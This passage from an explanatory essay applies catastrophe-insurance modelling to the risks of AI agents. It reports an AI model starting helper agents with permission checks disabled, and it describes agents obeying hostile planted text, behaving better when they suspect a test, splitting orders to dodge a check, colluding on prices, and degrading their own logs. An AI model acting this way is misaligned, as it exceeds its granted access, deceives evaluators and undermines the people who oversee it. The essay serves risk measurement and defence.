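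Suppose an upgrade halves the purchasing agent's chance of missing a faulty tool, from 0.10 to 0.05, and triples its chance of obeying hostile text, from 0.01 to 0.03. The average annual loss barely changes, from $7,210 to $7,130, but the return period of a $200,000 loss falls from 250 years to 83. A company that tracked only its average loss would miss the increased risk of a large loss.

#### An event set for each version

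The company could make a new event set for every version of the agent. It would mainly need to remeasure the agent's chance of missing each problem, since the rates of ambiguous orders and faulty tools depend mostly on employees and software suppliers. Measuring a 1% chance to within about 0.1 percentage points takes about 10,000 runs, which the company could automate.

This reply mostly works for an agent that keeps the same tools and job. The order check's figures also need new measurements, because a new model may make different mistakes. A model that can do something new is a bigger problem, because the old starting conditions won't include the new capability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its own assessment, the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model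 capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Trout and colleagues point out that a hidden flaw in AI agents has less time to build up losses than asbestos did, because developers rebuild large parts of the technology every few months.

#### The precedent of climate change

Shifting rates are no reason to reject the whole method. Hurricane rates change too, and modelers have kept using event sets as the climate warms. CHAZ, for instance, can simulate storms in a warmer climate.

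But CHAZ can do this only because it has equations that link storms to their surroundings, and even those leave it unclear whether storms will become more or less common. Nobody has an equation that turns a model's benchmark score into its chance of obeying hostile text. Trout and colleagues compare sudden changes in the behavior of many interacting agents to climate change. They note, however, that AI develops over months instead of decades and that the models of its risks are far less advanced.

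The difference in speed also affects outside review. Florida's approval of Moody's hurricane model lasts almost two and a half years. At the pace of the recent Fable releases, about 11 new versions would appear in that time.

### Spending limits in place of physics

Nature limits how strong a hurricane can get. The harm an AI agent can do has no comparable natural limit, but the agent's permissions can cap it. The bank's monthly limit caps the purchasing agent's loss curve at $200,000, however badly the agent behaves.

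Hurricane modelers have to estimate how strong a storm can get, whereas a company sets its AI agent's spending limit and can test that limit by attempting a larger payment.

An agent's permissions can fail, though, unlike the physical limit on a hurricane's strength. Anthropic found very rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 started helper agents with permission checks turned off. The model was trying to finish the user's task, not to cause harm. A purchasing agent with the same tendency might find a colleague's card number in an email and use it to complete an order.

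Suppose the limit fails in one in ten of the worst events, and the account holds $5 million. This adds an event with a return period of 2,500 years. The average annual loss rises by 27%, to $9,130, and the largest possible loss becomes 25 times as high. The limit's failure rate now matters more than most of the other numbers, even though the tester may never see the limit fail.

Limits also differ in how firmly they stop a loss. Gomes distinguishes hard caps from soft ones, where service continues in a cheaper form. The soft version of the formula can also describe a purchasing limit that a manager may waive:

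$$L=\min(K,S)+\rho\,\max(0,S-K)$$

Here $S$ is the loss without any limit and $\rho$ is the share of the excess that the manager approves. If an attacker requests $5 million and the manager approves 5% of the amount above $200,000, the company loses $440,000, more than twice its supposed maximum.

Limiting the deployment is still the strongest answer to any of the objections in this section, as long as someone other than the agent enforces the limit. A bank block on spending above $200,000 is much stronger than an instruction in the prompt not to exceed that amount. But the block limits only how much the agent spends, so it doesn't prevent the agent from ordering the wrong brake parts for $40 or emailing one supplier's bid to another.

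### Agents and attackers that respond

The bank's limit works the same way whether or not the agent recognizes a test. Most other numbers in the event set depend on how agents and attackers behave, and both may change their behavior in response to tests and defenses.

An attacker who learns that the order check flags prices 20% above normal can ask for 15% above normal instead. This kind of adaptation is also a problem for models of terrorism and cyber attacks. The table gives the order check a 0.20 chance of missing hostile text, but that figure applies at best to attackers who haven't studied the check.

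The agent's own failure rate may also be wrong because the agent can recognize that it is being tested, and this evaluation awareness seems to be increasing in the newest models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects Anthropic's figures for how often such awareness appeared to influence a model's choices during an automated audit. It appeared to do so in about a third of transcripts for three earlier models and in 43% for Mythos 5.2. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

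In a small experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave models an artificial task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a test of behavior. The sentence reduced Fable 5.2's rate of taking a shortcut from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test without the sentence, in which case even 34% would be too low an estimate of its rate when it doesn't suspect one.

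The effect on an event set could be large. Suppose the purchasing agent recognizes 80% of the tests with hostile text as tests and never fails those. A measured failure rate of 1% would then mean a rate of 5% in real use, and the return period of the worst loss would be 50 years instead of 250. The error is probably smaller for ambiguous orders, because an agent that suspects a test may read a request more carefully but can't choose to avoid a misunderstanding it hasn't noticed.

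#### Testing without the agent's knowledge

A company can hide tests in an agent's real work, much as retailers use mystery shoppers. It could set up a fake seller whose website contains hostile text, let the agent come across the site while making ordinary purchases, and have the bank block any payment to that seller.

*AutoHoney*, from Google DeepMind, describes a system that places opportunities to misbehave in four production codebases instead of artificial ones. Prompts and planted documents gave the models goals that conflicted with their task. Some models still recognized the test, so a realistic setting doesn't guarantee that models won't recognize it. Those that did usually misbehaved less, but some took the opportunity anyway.

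Artificial settings are often easy to spot. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in *Measuring alignment eval tells*, had AI agents examine 19 tests of whether models behave as intended and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly good at telling the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

The company can also run only a few blind tests, or the agent would come across fake sellers all the time. With 300 tests and 3 failures, the estimated failure rate is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. The 10,000 runs needed for a precise figure would equal a tenth of the company's yearly tasks. A company could use many ordinary tests for precision and a few blind ones to detect a large bias. That would probably reveal a fivefold error in the estimated failure rate, but not a 50% error. This approach wouldn't help with attackers,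 who will keep adapting however well the company hides its tests.

### Events that nobody listed

The purchasing agent's event set has three starting conditions, and it's easy to think of others. The agent might split a large order into small ones to avoid the order check. It might sign a contract that renews every year, or buy from a company under sanctions. Each missing event makes the curve too low, and the curve doesn't show that anything is missing. Catastrophe models had the same problem before Hurricane Katrina, when they left out levee breaches.

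Some events involve more than one agent. Trout and colleagues describe three types from earlier research: agents that fail to coordinate, agents that pursue conflicting goals, and agents that cooperate against the interests of users or society. Two companies' purchasing agents might bid against each other for the last pallet of paper until both reach their limits. Sellers' agents might learn to keep prices high together. Testing one agent at a time would reveal neither problem. Trout and colleagues estimate that at most 50 people worldwide study such failures full-time.

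Published scenarios for AI risks don't fill the gap. Touzet and colleagues found that these scenarios tend to focus on a single area, such as cyber attacks or biological weapons, and usually leave out part of the path from the source of the risk to the harm.

An agent that can use a computer can attempt nearly anything that a person can do with one, so a tester can't list every possible cause of a loss. Hurricane modelers' lists are also incomplete, but the modelers have a good idea of what a hurricane is.

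#### A list of exits

Testers may instead be able to list the actions through which an agent can cause harm. If the purchasing agent can only pay, place orders and send messages, every loss it causes must involve one of those three actions. For each action, a tester can then ask what the worst use would be and whether a safeguard would stop it, without knowing why the agent would do it. This would have covered the split orders and the renewing contract before anyone thought of them.

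The approach works well for an agent with a few narrow permissions but badly for one that can write and run its own code, because the ways that agent can act are nearly as open-ended as the causes of harm. The approach also doesn't supply rates for causes that nobody has thought of.

A company with good incident records can estimate the chance that its next incident will be of a type it hasn't recorded before. A method due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good divides the number of types that have appeared exactly once by the total number of incidents. If 40 incidents include 6 such types, the chance is about 6/40, or 15%. An insurer could use this figure to set a margin for non-modeled losses. But it doesn't show how large the new kind of loss will be, and it applies only if the agent and its work stay the same.

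### More tasks and more access

The amount of work done by real agents is growing quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that an index of AI incidents grew by about 100% a year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of AI use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by around 80% over the two years, but the yearly number of incidents roughly quadrupled. They caution that the data are too noisy and cover too short a time for strong conclusions.

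If the purchasing agent followed the same trend for a year, it would handle 450,000 tasks and have twice as many incidents, which would double its average annual loss to $14,420. A company that trusted the agent more might also raise the spending limits to $100,000 a day and $1 million a month. An attacker who used the new limits in full would raise the average to $23,380, more than three times the original figure, even though the agent had become less likely to fail at any one task.

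Insurers can handle changes in exposure because they model it separately from the hazard. When a coast gains new houses, they rerun the same storms against the new list of properties. A company can likewise rerun the same scenarios for its agent with an updated number of tasks and updated limits. It should also have better data than insurers had in 1992, since its software can log every task. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers base AI premiums partly on how much a customer uses AI, which often jumps when a company moves from trials to routine use.

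The separation works if the agent does more of the same work. New access is harder to model because it adds events as well as exposure. If the purchasing agent gets access to employees' email, it can find a card number or obey hostile text in a message, and the old table has no row for either event.

Past losses are also a poor guide to losses under higher limits. If several attacks each cost exactly $200,000 because the bank stopped payments at that amount, the company can't tell from the record how much the attackers would otherwise have taken. Gomes discusses standard corrections for this problem in data on capped use. These corrections depend on an assumption about how the missing losses are distributed, so before raising a limit, the company should test what an attacker could do under the new one.

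### One model behind a thousand companies

Exposure can also build up across companies. Suppose 1,000 companies use purchasing agents, and each has about a 1% chance of a serious agent failure in any quarter. On average, 10 companies have such a failure each quarter. An insurer that covers all of them wants to know the chance that 50 or more will have one in the same quarter.

If the failures are independent, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution:

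$$P(X\ge 50)=\sum_{k=50}^{1000}\binom{1000}{k}\,0.01^k\,0.99^{1000-k}$$

The result is about $8\times10^{-20}$, which is practically zero. Even 20 failures would occur only about once in 300 quarters.

Now suppose that half of each company's risk comes from a common shock, in which a model that they all use fails everywhere. In each quarter there is a 0.5% chance of this shock, and each company also has a 0.5% chance of failing on its own. One company's total chance of failure is

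$$0.005+0.995\times0.005=0.009975$$

or still about 1%, and the average is still about 10 failures per quarter. But all 1,000 companies now fail together about once in 200 quarters, or 50 years. If each failure costs $200,000, that quarter costs the insurer $200 million, compared with $4 million for 20 failures.

The record would give little warning. There is about a 90% chance that five years pass without the shock. In that case, the insurer would see about 5 apparently unrelated failures per quarter and conclude that the business was half as risky as it is.

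#### How much real companies share

Companies don't all use the same model, but many depend on the same few suppliers. Trout and colleagues report that three developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) account for over 80% of deployments, and that three cloud providers supply about 60% of the computing that agents rely on. A problem with a shared tool, a court ruling, or a hostile message that spreads from agent to agent could also affect many companies at once. Researchers have demonstrated some of these attacks, but none had caused a major loss when Trout and colleagues wrote.

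In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with what insurers publicly say they cover. They list six conditions that make a risk insurable, including that losses are independent. Of the hard cases they identified, they consider only dependence on a few models to be a truly new problem for insurers.

Spreading companies across several developers' models makes large losses more common but the very largest much rarer. Suppose that three models each serve 267 of the 1,000 companies, the remaining companies each use a different model, and each of the three models independently has a 0.5% chance per quarter of failing everywhere. At least 50 companies then fail together about once in 67 quarters, three times as often as when all 1,000 use a single model. But such a failure typically affects 267 companies instead of 1,000, and two of the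 three models fail in the same quarter only about once in 13,000 quarters.

Trout and colleagues mention two things that soften such shocks: developers offer several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup from another company. Backups should help a lot in an outage, which everyone notices at once. They help much less if a model starts to overpay unnoticed, because nobody knows to switch.

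#### Adding a shock to the event set

The tester can add the shock as a separate event, with a list of the companies it affects. Catastrophe models are best at this kind of event, since a hurricane is a common shock to thousands of houses. The list of companies that use an AI model replaces the list of insured houses.

The method's structure therefore transfers well, but its inputs are missing. Trout and colleagues write that nobody systematically tracks how many agents depend on the same models, cloud providers and tools. Even with perfect records of these dependencies, the rate of the shock would be largely a guess. After 20 quarters without a shock, the upper 95% bound on its rate would still be about 14% per quarter, almost 30 times the invented figure. An insurer can still use the event to check whether it could pay all 1,000 claims, since that check doesn't depend on the rate.

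### Harms without a price

Every loss in the purchasing example is in dollars, so the events can be ranked and their losses added up. Some harms are hard to measure in dollars. The wrong brake parts could injure someone. A leaked bid could damage a supplier's trust in the company, and an agent might unfairly turn away small suppliers for years without costing its owner anything.

Insurers mostly need to know only what they will have to pay, so their figures can leave out much of the harm, as they did after Hurricane Helene. A company or regulator that tests AI agents is usually responsible for a wider range of harm.

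Test results don't supply the missing unit. Touzet and colleagues stress that a model's capability score is an input to a risk estimate, and that decisions require estimates of harm and its likelihood. A rise from 60% to 70% on a hacking benchmark has no fixed value in dollars, injuries or anything else people care about.

A tester can draw a separate exceedance curve for each harm that can be counted, such as money lost, people injured and private records disclosed. If a new version of the purchasing agent is better on all three, the company doesn't have to weigh one harm against another. If it loses less money but discloses more records, the curves show the tradeoff, and the company still has to decide which harm matters more.

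Separate curves don't help with a harm that nobody can count, such as an agent making its own logs less reliable so that people can no longer supervise it. A fixed rule is more useful for this kind of harm. The company can require that the agent never have permission to change its logs, and test whether it can change them anyway.
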